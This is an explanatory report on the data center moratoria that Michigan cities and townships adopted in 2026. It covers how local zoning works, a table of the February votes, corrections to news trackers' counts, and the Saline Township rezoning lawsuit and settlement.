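# Michigan's local data center moratoria of February 2026

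## What a data center is and how Michigan communities control land use

In February 2026, several Michigan cities and townships, including Sterling Heights, South Lyon and the townships of Genoa, York and Ann Arbor, voted to stop accepting or approving applications for data centers, mostly for six to twelve months. The *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) from WKAR, Michigan State University's public broadcaster, listed at least 27 communities with a pause by 27 February. A very large project in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, had alarmed local boards, and a new state tax exemption was drawing developers to Michigan. Some communities voted for a pause without a developer to worry about. Ann Arbor Township officials had not heard even a rumor of one, according to WEMU's *Ann Arbor Township passes 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). Boards were still voting late in the year, and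 Alpena Township, on Lake Huron, adopted a one-year pause in November, according to The Alpena News's *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

### Data centers, small and very large

A data center is a room or building full of computers, called servers, that store and process data for people elsewhere. It also has networking equipment that links the servers to the internet, electrical equipment that protects them from fluctuations in the power supply, and machinery that cools them. Websites, streaming video, and the software of banks and hospitals all run in data centers, and dozens have operated in Michigan for years with little public notice. Counts vary. Sarah Mills and Ann Wilkinson's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (University of Michigan, 2026) cites nine from a federal atlas and about 44 from local reporting, and attributes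 the difference to how broadly people define the term. The Mining Journal's *How easily could a big data center set up in rural Michigan?* (2026) gives about 75.

Artificial intelligence has led companies to build larger data centers. To train a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, a company splits one computation across many thousands of specialized chips. It places the chips close together because they have to exchange results constantly. Answering the questions of millions of users then takes many more chips. The chips turn electricity into heat, so a site with more computing also needs more cooling equipment. Developers therefore describe their largest sites by electric power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts), as often as by floor area.

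The smallest data centers, such as a local business's server room, may be no bigger than a closet and need no land of their own. A small commercial data center needs a building lot. One developer applied in 2026 to put a data center on 3.45 acres in Garfield Township, near Traverse City, according to The Ticker's *Garfield Township Tees Up Data Center Moratorium; Incomplete Application Submitted for Project*. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026), a report from a nonpartisan policy group, describes many of these smaller facilities as nearly indistinguishable from office buildings.

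The University of Michigan guide uses "hyperscale" for data centers with more than 5,000 servers and anywhere from 10,000 to millions of square feet. That range is too wide to help a zoning board much, so power demand is a more useful measure. The projects at issue in Michigan draw from about 100 megawatts to more than a gigawatt. The Saline Township project would draw 1,400 megawatts, according to the guide, and WKAR equated its load with that of roughly 1.1 million homes. At the same rate, a single 100-megawatt building uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes.

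The amount of land a data center uses is not proportional to its power needs. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory have proposed a data center in Ypsilanti Township with 220,000 square feet of floor area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township combats nuclear weapons data center*. On one floor, it would cover about five acres of the 124-acre site. The Saline Township campus has ten times the floor area, at 2.2 million square feet, and Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) reports that it would be the largest in the state. Its power needs equal a little over 4 percent of Michigan's total generating capacity in 2024. Campuses of this class take up hundreds of acres, and a developer asked to rezone 1,000 acres in Howell Township, northwest of Ann Arbor.

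A hyperscale data center needs a site with a lot of land, a transmission line with spare capacity, a fiber-optic connection and, if the cooling system uses water, a source of water. Farmland near a high-voltage line often has most of these and costs less than land in a city, so rural townships have tended to be the places that must decide whether to allow the centers. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state body that regulates electric utilities, can attach conditions to a utility's special contract with a data center, but it has no say over where data centers are built, which is mostly a local decision.

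### Who decides in a township and in a city

Townships govern more than 96 percent of Michigan's land. The state has 1,240 of them, according to the Michigan Townships Association's *10 Facts About Michigan Townships*, with populations ranging from 15 to about 100,000. Each township has an elected board made up of a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and two or four trustees, all serving four-year terms. As the township's legislature, the board adopts ordinances, including the zoning ordinance, and votes on data center moratoriums.

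The board works alongside a planning commission, whose appointed members study land-use questions, hold hearings and make recommendations. In small communities, some people serve on both. Tim Boal of Howell Township did when data center developers approached the township, and he told Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, that a year earlier he could barely have described what a data center was. A zoning administrator or planning staff handle the day-to-day work, or a hired consultant does if the township is too small to employ anyone. The local ordinance determines who approves a given permit. MSU Extension's *Who should decide if a zoning permit is issued?* explains that state law lets a community give that decision to a staff official, the planning commission or the elected board.

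A city controls land use in much the same way as a township, but through an elected council instead of a board. Both get their zoning power from the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006). Beyond zoning, a township has only the powers that state law expressly grants or fairly implies, while a city has home rule and may do almost anything the law does not forbid.

Township and city residents also have different ways to fight a zoning change. In a township, they can petition to put an approved change to a public vote. In a city, nearby landowners can file a protest petition, which raises the majority the council needs to approve it.

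Local zoning does not cover all land. Zoning is optional, and some townships have none, though a county's zoning may apply there. Public universities are exempt, so Ypsilanti Township's board could do little more than campaign against the University of Michigan project.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a developer has agreed to buy 300 acres of farmland beside a transmission line and wants to build a hyperscale data center there.

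A township's master plan sets out where homes, farms, shops and industry should go over the long term. The planning commission normally adopts it after at least one public hearing. The plan includes a future land use map that looks 20 years or more ahead. It does not itself permit or forbid a data center, but zoning must be based on it. A developer has a much better case if the map shows the land as future industry rather than permanent farmland.

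The zoning ordinance is binding. It divides the township into districts, such as agricultural, residential and industrial, and lists the uses allowed in each, along with rules on matters such as height and distance from the property line. The zoning map shows each parcel's current district. It can differ considerably from the future land use map, and MSU Extension's *A zoning plan is a required part of master plans in Michigan* notes that a community may need several rezonings over the years to make the two match.

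If the 300 acres were in an industrial district that permits data centers "by right," the project would have to meet the written standards but would not need a discretionary vote. Michigan communities very commonly treat industry this way. Neighbors might dislike the project, but the township would have already decided to allow data centers there when it adopted the ordinance.

The ordinance might instead list data centers as a special land use, which the district allows only after a case-by-case review. The township must publish a notice and mail it to owners and occupants within 300 feet, any of whom can ask for a public hearing. The reviewing body may deny the request, approve it or approve it with conditions, and must give its reasons in writing. Officials have more discretion than they do over a use by right, but Article V of the Zoning Enabling Act requires the ordinance to state the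 standards beforehand and the township to approve any request that meets them. Officials can judge matters such as whether the project is compatible with its neighbors and whether roads and utilities can carry the load, and they can impose reasonable conditions to protect neighbors, roads and utilities.

Farmland is usually in an agricultural district that does not allow large industry. A data center developer must then request a rezoning, which changes the land's district and therefore its permitted uses. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected board has the final vote. The board has the most discretion in this kind of decision because it is changing the law rather than applying it. A township can still be sued for refusing, as Saline Township was.

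An ordinary rezoning also has a drawback for the township because it attaches to the land, so every use allowed in the new district becomes available, whatever the developer said at the hearing. Two other procedures tie the approval to a particular project, where the local ordinance provides for them. In a conditional rezoning, the developer volunteers limits on what it will build, and the township may accept them but may not impose its own. In a planned unit development, the two sides agree on the uses and design together, under more flexible rules. *Planning and Zoning for Everyone*, a Michigan Association of Planning booklet for residents, covers both procedures and whether citizens have a say in each kind of approval.

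The last step is review of the site plan, a drawing of the buildings, parking, utilities and natural features. The reviewer, in most communities the planning commission, checks the plan against the ordinance and other applicable law and must approve it if it complies. Garfield Township's planning director would not put the 3.45-acre project forward for approval because its site plan was incomplete. Once a plan is complete, the reviewer cannot reject it because the township does not want a data center. Residents who first hear of a project at this stage are generally too late to argue about whether the land should be used for one.

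### The gap in the old ordinances, and the pause

At every one of these steps, officials apply existing written standards, but in early 2026 many places had none for data centers. Marengo Township, in Calhoun County, noted in its *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that its zoning ordinance did not define data centers or regulate them or any similar use. Genoa Township's officials wrote much the same in a memo to their board, according to Mathews's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township* (2026).

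Representatives of developers and local governments agree that this gap in local zoning is common. Varnum's *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026), a note from a law firm that works for developers, says that local zoning was written decades before anyone had facilities of this size or power demand in mind. Shanna Draheim of the Michigan Municipal League, which speaks for local governments, told Bridge Michigan that small towns had planned for industry but expected little beyond small factories and warehouses.

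When a developer applies to build a data center under an ordinance that does not list that use, the zoning administrator has to decide whether it is similar enough to a listed use, such as a warehouse or light manufacturing. If it is, the developer may be able to build by right under standards meant for a warehouse. Those standards may not limit a steady hum at night or require a screen of trees, because the township never expected an industrial district to border houses. If a data center is not similar enough to any listed use, it is not allowed anywhere in the township. The developer can then argue that the township is practicing exclusionary zoning, which Michigan law forbids with exceptions.

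Mills and Wilkinson would not attribute all of this to data centers. Michigan has had little new industry on open land in 30 years, and they argue that many communities have not looked hard at their industrial districts in that time. One remedy they suggest is to make any large industrial building, possibly above 15,000 square feet, a special land use and to limit sound and light across the whole district. That seems right but incomplete, since they also point out that data centers run around the clock and make a constant noise that many factories do not.

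Either remedy takes months. Someone has to draft the text, the planning commission has to hold a hearing and make a recommendation, and the board has to vote. Often the master plan needs revising first. A developer who applies in the meantime can press for a decision under the old text.

A moratorium is a temporary stop, set by a local government, on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for a kind of development. Marengo Township's runs for one year or until the township adopts regulations. Moratoria predate the data center boom. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association, in Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*, recalled their use for wind turbines in the early 2000s. Some are short. The city of Mason, south of Lansing, enacted one on 6 January 2026 and lifted it on 3 February, after adopting a new zoning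 district. Varnum's lawyers say some municipalities have also used moratoria to delay or discourage projects they oppose.

A moratorium generally does not affect development that a community has already allowed. In Genoa Township, an existing planned unit development agreement allowed a 200,000-square-foot data center building, and the township's lawyers advised that the moratorium could not block it. Lyon Township, in Oakland County, paused new applications in May 2026, but the pause did not affect a 1.8-million-square-foot campus it had already approved.

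For everything else, the township now has time to write rules. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that they usually begin with the master plan, to work out where a data center could fit. They then choose zoning districts for data centers of different types and sizes and write standards for each into the zoning text, supported by studies of water, electric capacity and noise. He thought six months to a year might be a tight schedule for this work.

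## The February 2026 votes and how many communities had paused

At least 18 Michigan communities adopted a pause on data centers in February 2026. Two trackers list York Township for that month, but its board only introduced a moratorium in February and adopted it on 10 March. Including earlier votes, at least 36 communities had voted for a pause by 27 February, compared with the "27+" that WKAR reported that day. In at least eight of the 18, no developer had applied when the board or council voted.

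The table lists the votes in date order and includes York's for comparison. A dash marks a detail missing from the minutes, notice or news account.

| Community | Date of vote | Length | Result | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa Township | 2 February | 6 months, extendable by 6 | Unanimous | No zoning rules for data centers; no application |
| Lenox Township | 2 February | 4 months, extendable by 4 | — | Need to review zoning and infrastructure |
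| Sterling Heights | 3 February | 12 months | Unanimous | Proposals in nearby communities; none in the city |
| Lodi Township | 3 February | 180 days | — | Nearby proposals; no zoning rules for data centers |
| Sharon Township | 5 February | 12 months | 5–0 | Applications elsewhere in the region |
| Hayes Township | 9 February | 180 days | Unanimous | Fears about a former nuclear plant site; no proposal |
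| Solon Township | 9 February | 6 months | 5–0 | Developers' interest in farmland; no application |
| South Lyon | 10 February | 12 months | — | A project proposed in Lyon Township |
| Erie Township | 10 February | — | — | — |
| York Township | First reading 10 February; adopted 10 March | 6 months | — | A possible project on 412 acres |
| Williamstown Township | 11 February | 12 months | — | Need to study regulations |
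| Caledonia Township | Week of 9 February | 6 months, from 1 January | — | Developers' inquiries; no proposal |
| Ann Arbor Township | 16 February | 12 months | — | Projects elsewhere in the county; none in the township |
| Dexter Township | 17 February | 180 days | — | Proposals across the region; none in the township |
| Eagle Township | 17 February | — | — | Need to study data centers and update zoning |
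| Holly Township | 18 February | — | — | — |
| Big Rapids Township | 23 February | 12 months, extendable | Unanimous | Concerns about water, electricity and noise |
| Marengo Township | 24 February | 12 months, extendable | 5–0 | No zoning rules for data centers |
| Cascade Township | 25 February | 6 months, extendable by 6 | Unanimous | Residents' concerns, including water; no developer |

### The first week

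Genoa Township's board voted on a data center moratorium on Monday 2 February (Genoa Charter Township, 2026). The township manager, Kelly VanMarter, thought six months would be enough to research data centers and work with the planning commission on zoning amendments, and her staff had already begun a draft. Mathews reported that she also told the board to be careful about the moratorium's length. She thought the township could take as long as it reasonably needed to write rules, but could not use a moratorium to block a project on purpose.

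Lenox Township, northeast of Detroit, began the shortest pause of the month on the same day. It lasted four months, with an option for four more. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of the pauses, reports that Lenox wanted time to review its zoning and infrastructure without risking exclusionary zoning.

Sterling Heights, a large Detroit suburb, voted the next night. Jake Parcell, the city planner, told the council that the city lacked the 200 or more acres that developers had sought for hyperscale data centers elsewhere, according to WXYZ's *Sterling Heights City Council approves moratorium on data centers* (2026). The city does have industrial parcels that could hold smaller data centers, and its ordinance already permitted data centers in five zoning districts but had no rules specific to them. *Sterling Heights puts pause on data centers* (Winkelman, 2026) reported that city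 staff expected smaller data centers to follow as offshoots of the hyperscale ones.

The planning department was open to data centers, describing them to the council as a source of taxable investment that would need little from city services and could reuse old industrial sites. Councilman Henry Yanez doubted that the city would attract any, but he saw no harm in studying the matter. Councilwoman Barbara Ziarko told WXYZ that nobody had approached the city yet, though a factory closure could one day free up a large parcel. The city planned to rewrite its whole zoning code during the year, including rules on the size of data centers, their distance from neighbors, noise and cooling water. *Michigan Moratoria* dates the existing code to 1978.

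Two townships in Washtenaw County, where the Saline Township project is, also voted that week. Lodi Township adopted a 180-day pause on 3 February and referred zoning amendments to its consultants and planning commission. The pause took effect on 11 February, according to *Michigan Moratoria*.

Sharon Township's five board members voted unanimously on 5 February for a pause of up to twelve months. Their resolution, which appears in The Sun Times News' *Sharon Twp* (2026), cites a "myriad" of data center applications across southern Michigan over the previous year. The board wrote that it did not know whether data centers would be compatible with the township's other land uses or whether its own rules were good enough to regulate them, but it did not claim to have found a particular problem.

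### The second week

In Solon Township, north of Grand Rapids, residents already knew of a possible site. The Right Place, a regional economic development agency, had been helping developers look for land. FOX 17's *Solon Township approves 6-month moratorium on data center proposals* (2026) reports that one location under consideration was west of Highway 131, behind the Cedarfield neighborhood. One resident put the parcel at 800 acres. No developer had submitted an application or site plan, so the data center's size and water source were unknown.

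The township's planning commission recommended a 90-day moratorium on 28 January. Its chair, Rick Sevey, wanted time to study data centers before an application arrived, and one member suggested calling municipalities that already had them. More than 40 people then spoke, according to Solon Township's *Minutes* (2026). Most opposed the project or worried about problems such as dry or contaminated wells, higher electric bills and the loss of farmland. Jim VanSyckle, however, thought a data center would be good for the future and pointed out that people who stream video already depend on data centers.

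Several speakers thought 90 days was too short. Kara Bolt asked for nine to twelve months, recalling that in 2017 the township had paused a condominium development for a year and then for another six months. She suggested that a hyperscale data center needed far more scrutiny than condominiums. On 9 February the township board voted 5–0 for a six-month moratorium (Solon Township, 2026). The supervisor, Robert Ellick, told the audience that he did not care whether the township had a data center and had not heard of data centers until the previous summer. In July the board extended the moratorium to twelve months, and one trustee, Mark Hoskins, cautioned that going past that could invite a lawsuit (Solon Township, 2026).

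Hayes Township, on Lake Michigan just north of Charlevoix, voted the same night as Solon. It had no proposals, and its supervisor, Bill Conklin, was not sure it had a commercial or industrial parcel big enough for a data center. *Charlevoix-area township passes data center moratorium* (Keenan-Kurgan, 2026) reported that residents feared someone might restart Big Rock Point, a decommissioned nuclear plant in the township, to power a data center. The plant's owner had finished dismantling it in 2006, so it could not be restarted. A developer could still propose to build on the site, and *Michigan Moratoria* describes the township's concern as possible redevelopment there.

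The Hayes board considered waiting until its next meeting. One person at the meeting objected that news coverage of the township's lack of rules could attract developers. The board removed two exemptions that residents saw as loopholes, then voted that night for a 180-day pause.

South Lyon's council considered a six-month pause on Tuesday 10 February and lengthened it to twelve months to match Northville, another suburb northwest of Detroit. Northville's council had approved its pause unanimously in January, before receiving any proposal, according to WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026).

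South Lyon officials had in mind a data center proposed in neighboring Lyon Township, and they had attended meetings about it. The developer had described large lithium-ion batteries for backup power, and city officials understood that the project would have to draw its water from the local aquifer. Mayor Stephen Kennedy told the council that the ordinance would not keep data centers out of the city but would let it control their size, according to *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications* (Rajkovic, 2026). The pause could not stop the Lyon Township project because the city's zoning ends at its boundary.

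Other votes that week received less attention. Erie Township adopted Ordinance 132 on 10 February, according to its *Limited Moratorium on the development of Data Centers* (2026). Williamstown Township, east of Lansing, adopted a one-year moratorium as Ordinance 60 on 11 February, according to the legal notice in Lansing City Pulse, *Williamstown Township, Ordinance #60 Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A meeting synopsis from Williamstown Township (2026) shows that its board had already approved a 12-month moratorium on 14 January, so a tracker could reasonably use either date. The table uses 11 February because the board adopted the ordinance that day.

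Caledonia Township, southeast of Grand Rapids, had a more immediate reason to act because developers had asked about land at 68th Street and Kraft Avenue, although none had made a proposal. The township had already designated the land for industrial use, which its supervisor, Bryan Harrison, said would include data centers. He added that the zoning predated the newer and larger kinds. During the week of 9 February, the board voted for a six-month pause and backdated it to 1 January, according to FOX 17's *Caledonia Township puts 6-month pause on data center development*. This left the township less than five months after the vote to write new standards.

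### York Township's two readings

Developers had shown interest in a site in York Township, which borders Saline Township. *Michigan Moratoria* describes a possible hyperscale project there, tied to a developer called the Sansone Group, on 412 acres owned by Toyota. WKAR and *Michigan Moratoria* both date the township's pause to 12 February.

The township's own notices show a different history. The Sun Times News' *York Twp* (2026) reports that the board introduced the ordinance for a first reading on 10 February and left the second reading and adoption for its next regular meeting. A second notice, The Sun Times News' *York Charter Twp* (2026), confirms that the board adopted it as Ordinance 167 on 10 March. A synopsis of the March meeting, also in The Sun Times News, lists the moratorium under unfinished business.

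The 12 February date probably came from news coverage of the first reading. The entry in *Michigan Moratoria* cites "web reporting" for a vote to enact the pause on that day, but also describes the moratorium as under consideration and marks it as pending. The notices are better evidence because the township clerk issued them as the official record of the ordinance. They also show that York had no moratorium in force for four weeks after most people would have assumed it did, and a developer could have applied during that time.

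A first reading does not guarantee adoption at the next meeting. On 9 February, all six board members present in Monitor Township, outside Bay City, voted to introduce a one-year moratorium, according to the township's *Regular Township Board Meeting* (2026). On 23 March, the board voted 6–1 to put the same ordinance back on its agenda and moved to introduce it again (Monitor Township, 2026). Fenton Township was also at the first-reading stage in February, with a 12-month pause. The table leaves out both townships because neither had adopted a pause by the end of February.

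### The second half of the month

Ann Arbor Township's board voted for a twelve-month moratorium on Monday 16 February. It assigned a subcommittee to review the master plan, the zoning ordinance and the township's police power (its general authority to protect public health and safety). WEMU reported that the subcommittee expected to finish in about nine months, which would leave the board about three months to turn the findings into an ordinance before the moratorium ended.

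On 17 February the board of Dexter Township, in the same county, adopted a shorter pause of 180 days so that a committee could check whether the master plan and ordinances were adequate for data centers. The supervisor, Lonnie Scott, said the pause was necessary because projects were appearing so quickly in the region (Huhman, 2026, *Dexter Township and the Complexity of Data Centers*). By late June no developer had submitted a proposal, and the planning commission was still working through a draft ordinance (Dexter Township, 2026, *Public Participation Encouraged at Upcoming Planning Commission Meetings*). The pause would expire in mid-August.

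Two other townships discussed moratoria on 17 February, and only one adopted a pause. Eagle Township, northwest of Lansing, passed a resolution to update its zoning ordinance to allow moratoria, then a second resolution imposing a moratorium on data centers. Six residents attended, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Eagle Township, 2/17/26 Board Meeting Synopsis* (2026).

Norvell Township, near Jackson, took the same two steps more slowly. Its attorney recommended first amending the zoning ordinance, with a planning commission hearing and a board vote, to let the board adopt moratoria by resolution. The board could then pause data centers in a separate vote, according to Norvell Township (2026). Norvell therefore ended February without a pause, although it could reuse its attorney's procedure for other new land uses.

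On 18 February, Holly Township, in Oakland County, approved a moratorium on permits for "data processing centers" (Holly Township, *Regular Meeting Synopsis*, 2026). Big Rapids Township followed at a special meeting on 23 February, where all six board members present voted in favor. The Big Rapids moratorium lasts a year, and the board can extend it by up to six months at a time (Big Rapids Charter Township, 2026).

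Marengo Township's board voted 5–0 for a one-year moratorium on 24 February. According to the township, the ordinance took effect only after a summary appeared in a local newspaper on 6 March, so the moratorium was not yet in force at the end of February.

Cascade Township, near Grand Rapids, held the last of these votes on Wednesday 25 February. Some residents complained that the township's recently passed zoning rules had no specific protections against data centers. Supervisor Grace Lesperance had said lawyers were drafting those protections separately because the subject was so technical. The board approved a six-month moratorium, with another six months if necessary, and set up a temporary subcommittee, according to FOX 17's *Cascade Township pauses data center development for six months*.

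No developer had approached Cascade Township, but many residents already had PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in their water. Tom Gottlick, whose water contains PFAS, told FOX 17 that clean drinking water for existing residents had to come first (*Cascade Township pauses data centers as neighbors raise water concerns*). Lesperance thought it was too early to decide for or against data centers but said she was very hesitant to allow any.

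Of the 18 communities, seven chose six months or 180 days and seven chose twelve months. The length had little to do with how close a project was. Ann Arbor Township chose a year though no developer was even rumored, while Solon and Caledonia, where developers were looking at particular sites, chose six months. Genoa based its length on how much time staff thought they needed, and South Lyon copied another city's. Officials could agree to a pause without agreeing on whether they wanted a data center. At least eight of the votes were unanimous, including the one in Sterling Heights, where planners saw data centers as an opportunity.

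### What the trackers counted in February

Bridge Michigan reported in early February that, by its own tally, at least 19 communities had "passed or proposed" moratoria, a figure that included places that had not yet adopted one. WKAR's coverage soon dropped that distinction. *Data centers could play a role in 2026 midterm election campaigns* (2026) stated, citing the Bridge Michigan report, that nearly 20 communities had put moratoria in place. On 20 February, *DTE advances new data center agreements as Michigan communities set ground rules* (2026) put the number of communities under a moratorium at 19 or more.

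A week later, WKAR's tracker gave two totals on one page. The summary at the top referred to "27+" communities, while the list further down named 25 and gave a newsroom-confirmed total of "at least 25." WKAR did not explain the difference, but the higher total may include Ann Arbor and Dexter townships, which the page listed as having "reported" moratoria in a separate section for proposed ones.

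Only eight of the 25 moratoria date from February: Lenox, Lodi, Sterling Heights, Solon, Hayes, South Lyon, York and Big Rapids. Nine date from January and eight from 2025. The oldest is Clark Township's, in the Upper Peninsula, from June 2025. *Michigan Moratoria* traces it to a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in nearby Dafter Township and to a wish to keep out incompatible industry.

WKAR's list needs several corrections:

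- York does not belong on it, because its board had not yet adopted the ordinance. That leaves 24.
- Ann Arbor, Dexter and Erie townships do belong on it. WKAR had itself reported the first two as adopted a week earlier, and its entry for Erie described the moratorium as enacted even though it was in the section for proposals. That makes 27.
- Eight other February adopters do not appear anywhere on the page: Genoa, Sharon, Williamstown, Caledonia, Eagle, Holly, Marengo and Cascade. That makes 35.
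- Greenwood Township is missing too. It adopted a moratorium 5–0 on 21 January at a special meeting that lasted 16 minutes, according to Greenwood Township's *Special Meeting Minutes* (2026). That makes 36.

This total is a minimum, since trackers may have missed votes in other small townships. It also counts votes, and slightly fewer pauses were in force on 27 February. Marengo's had not started, and Dundee Township's 90-day pause, which WKAR listed as extended in October 2025, may already have expired.

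Sharon, Williamstown and Eagle recorded their votes in legal notices or meeting synopses, which a newsroom could miss unless it was checking hundreds of townships. This explains part of the undercount, but the trackers also left out Genoa, Caledonia and Cascade, where local stations covered the votes. The trackers were probably assembling their lists from whatever coverage they came across.

The errors also make it look as if votes surged in late February. WKAR's count rose from 19 to at least 25 between 20 and 27 February, but only three of the month's 18 votes took place in those seven days, in Big Rapids, Marengo and Cascade. WKAR listed only the Big Rapids vote, so most of the increase came from its finding older moratoria. It also dated two votes a day late. Sterling Heights voted on 3 February and Hayes on 9 February.

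### The count after February

By late April two new tallies gave very different totals. *Michigan Moratoria* counted 34 "instruments," a category that covered more than communities with a pause. It included the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians' moratorium on its own land, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's moratorium on supplying water to data centers, and a moratorium that Mason had lifted. It also included the Detroit city council's request that the mayor consider withholding permits for two years. One of the 34 entries was a catch-all for "other reported" moratoria.

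The status labels in *Michigan Moratoria* are inconsistent. Its summary lists 29 instruments in force and four pending, but its entries mark 15 as pending. Several of those entries, including South Lyon's, also describe the moratorium as active. The inventory has no entries for Genoa, Cascade, Ann Arbor or Dexter townships. It is most useful for details of individual pauses, such as Lenox's option to extend, and less reliable for a total count.

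MLive, a Michigan news site, counted only cities and townships that had passed a moratorium and found 51. They covered 1,466 square miles, about the size of Rhode Island, according to Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up, some 1,500 square miles in Michigan* (2026). Their moratoria ranged from 90 days to two years. The article called its total "almost surely an undercount." If 36 communities had voted by the end of February, the number rose by at least 15 over the next two months. Starting from WKAR's count of 27 instead would suggest an increase of 24.

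Fourteen of the 51 communities were in Washtenaw County, and most of those had voted after the Saline Township project won approval. Pauses were more scattered elsewhere. The 51 communities covered 1,466 square miles by MLive's count, or 2.5 percent of the state's land, an average of about 29 square miles each. About 4 percent of Michigan's more than 1,300 jurisdictions with zoning power had a pause. Sarah Mills, the University of Michigan planning professor, took this to mean that much of the state was still open to developers.

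The area figure is only a rough guide to how much land was unavailable. Much of the land in any township was never suitable for a hyperscale data center, and a pause may exempt projects approved earlier, as Genoa's does. But a single pause can matter a great deal if it covers one of the few large sites near spare electric capacity.

Meridian Township, next to Lansing, adopted a pause in late May, although it had no data center proposals either, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). That brought the total to at least 52 communities by June. By then MLive had raised its estimate of the area they covered to more than 1,500 square miles.

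Lansing followed in July with a six-month pause. The February votes with a recorded tally were unanimous, but in Lansing Councilmember Jeremy Garza cast the only vote against, because he thought a pause sent the wrong message. He argued in Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) that other companies also make noise and use water, and asked why the council was singling out data centers when it could apply environmental rules to all development. His objection is reasonable if the city's concern is noise or water in general, but it is weaker against a pause meant to settle where buildings of an unfamiliar size should go.

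Garfield Township's trustees voted unanimously on 25 August for a one-year pause. They had first adopted a detailed procedure for imposing moratoria, which the supervisor, Joe McManus, hoped would help the pause survive a legal challenge. Unlike most of the February votes, this one delayed an actual proposal, the small data center planned near Traverse City (Milligan, 2026, *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*).

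*Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers* (Penn, 2026) reports that Richland Township in Kalamazoo County paused both data centers and battery storage in November. The same month, every member present at Alpena Township's board meeting voted for its one-year pause, The Alpena News reported. Adding Meridian, Lansing, Garfield, Richland and Alpena to MLive's 51 gives at least 56 communities that had adopted a pause by December 2026. The number still in force is probably lower, because many of the early pauses were short. Lenox Township's, for example, had to end by the beginning of October, even with its one extension.

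## The Saline Township project and the lawsuit that let it proceed

Most of Washtenaw County's pauses followed events in Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people. Its board refused to rezone land for a data center in September 2025, was sued two days later and settled within five weeks.

### The request and the refusal

Related Digital, a data center developer that the real estate firm Related Companies had launched earlier in 2025, brought its proposal to the township that summer. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, told The Sun Times News that officials had not sought a data center or discussed this one in advance. In July the company applied to rezone about 575 acres of farmland north of Michigan Avenue and planned to build on 250 of them. It asked for a conditional rezoning, offering to limit the land to a data center.

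The planning commission held a hearing and rejected the request, and on 10 September the township board voted 4–1 against it. Residents at the meeting objected to noise, lights, traffic and the loss of farmland and habitat, according to Planet Detroit (2025), an environmental news site. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it. She also argued that demand for data centers was regional, with no specific demand for one in Saline Township (Planet Detroit, 2025).

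### The lawsuit

On 12 September the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued the township in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. They asked the court to order the township not to interfere with the project. The landowners included the Finkbeiner and Wilkin families and a company called Feldkamp Siblings.

Their main claim was exclusionary zoning. Michigan law generally forbids a community from totally prohibiting a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. Saline Township's ordinance included an industrial and research district, called I-1, but the township had never put any land in it, and its future land use map set none aside for industry. The developer's lawyers called the district "mere window dressing," according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

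The plaintiffs added that few if any other places in the township had the size, terrain, roads and electrical connections that the project needed. Several 345-kilovolt transmission lines cross the property, and the developer said the lines had enough unused capacity to supply the project.

The Sun Times News (2025) published excerpts from the complaint that include two further counts. The plaintiffs argued that the board had not based its refusal on the standards in the zoning ordinance and state law, and that the township had violated due process because it had no reasonable interest in limiting the land to farms and large residential lots.

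About 80 residents came to a special meeting on 24 September to hear from Lucas and from David Landry, a municipal lawyer who would defend the township on behalf of its insurer. Landry thought the plaintiffs had evidence for their main claim. He said that a data center was a legal use and that a court could look for demonstrated need across the surrounding area, possibly all of Washtenaw County. If it did, Zink's point about regional demand would help the plaintiffs more than the township.

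Landry also told residents that exclusionary zoning is difficult to disprove unless a project would have a severe impact on infrastructure. The board's best argument for such an impact was probably Zink's concern about the fire department, but the developer soon offered money to address it.

### Why the board settled

On 1 October the board and planning commission spent two hours in closed session with the lawyers. The board then voted 4–1 to pursue a settlement. Since four of the five members had voted against the rezoning in September, at least three must have changed position. One was Zink, who looked down for several seconds before voting yes, according to Sheldon in *Saline Township Votes to Negotiate Data Center Settlement*. Supervisor Jim Marion, who cast the only no vote, told Inside Climate News that the township could deal with a loss in court if it happened.

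Money was a large part of the decision. Lucas had warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages on behalf of the landowners, and he mentioned a northern Michigan township recently ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. Saline Township's insurance covered only up to $500,000 for zoning litigation, and legal fees would use up much of that. The township collects about $754,000 a year in property tax, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*, so a $50 million judgment would equal about 66 years of revenue. Trustee Tom Hammond said that a defeat would have forced the board to raise taxes.

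The $50 million figure came from a different dispute, though, and the plaintiffs had not yet claimed any damages. Lucas called such an outcome rare. Tim Bruneau, a resident who opposed the project, told Planet Detroit that the lawyers had scared the board with the figure. He thought the township should have refused to settle or asked for much more. The board could not have known what a court would award, but even a small fraction of $50 million would have exceeded its insurance coverage.

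Officials also doubted that winning the lawsuit would preserve the land. Lucas told residents that someone could still develop the property later, even as a data center. The owners had already withdrawn it from the state's farmland preservation program, which he took as a sign that they meant to stop farming it. He thought houses were the likely alternative and would bring more traffic and less revenue. One of the families, the Finkbeiners, told The Sun Times News that they had sold only about 100 acres and still farmed several hundred, which does not contradict Lucas's view of the site itself.

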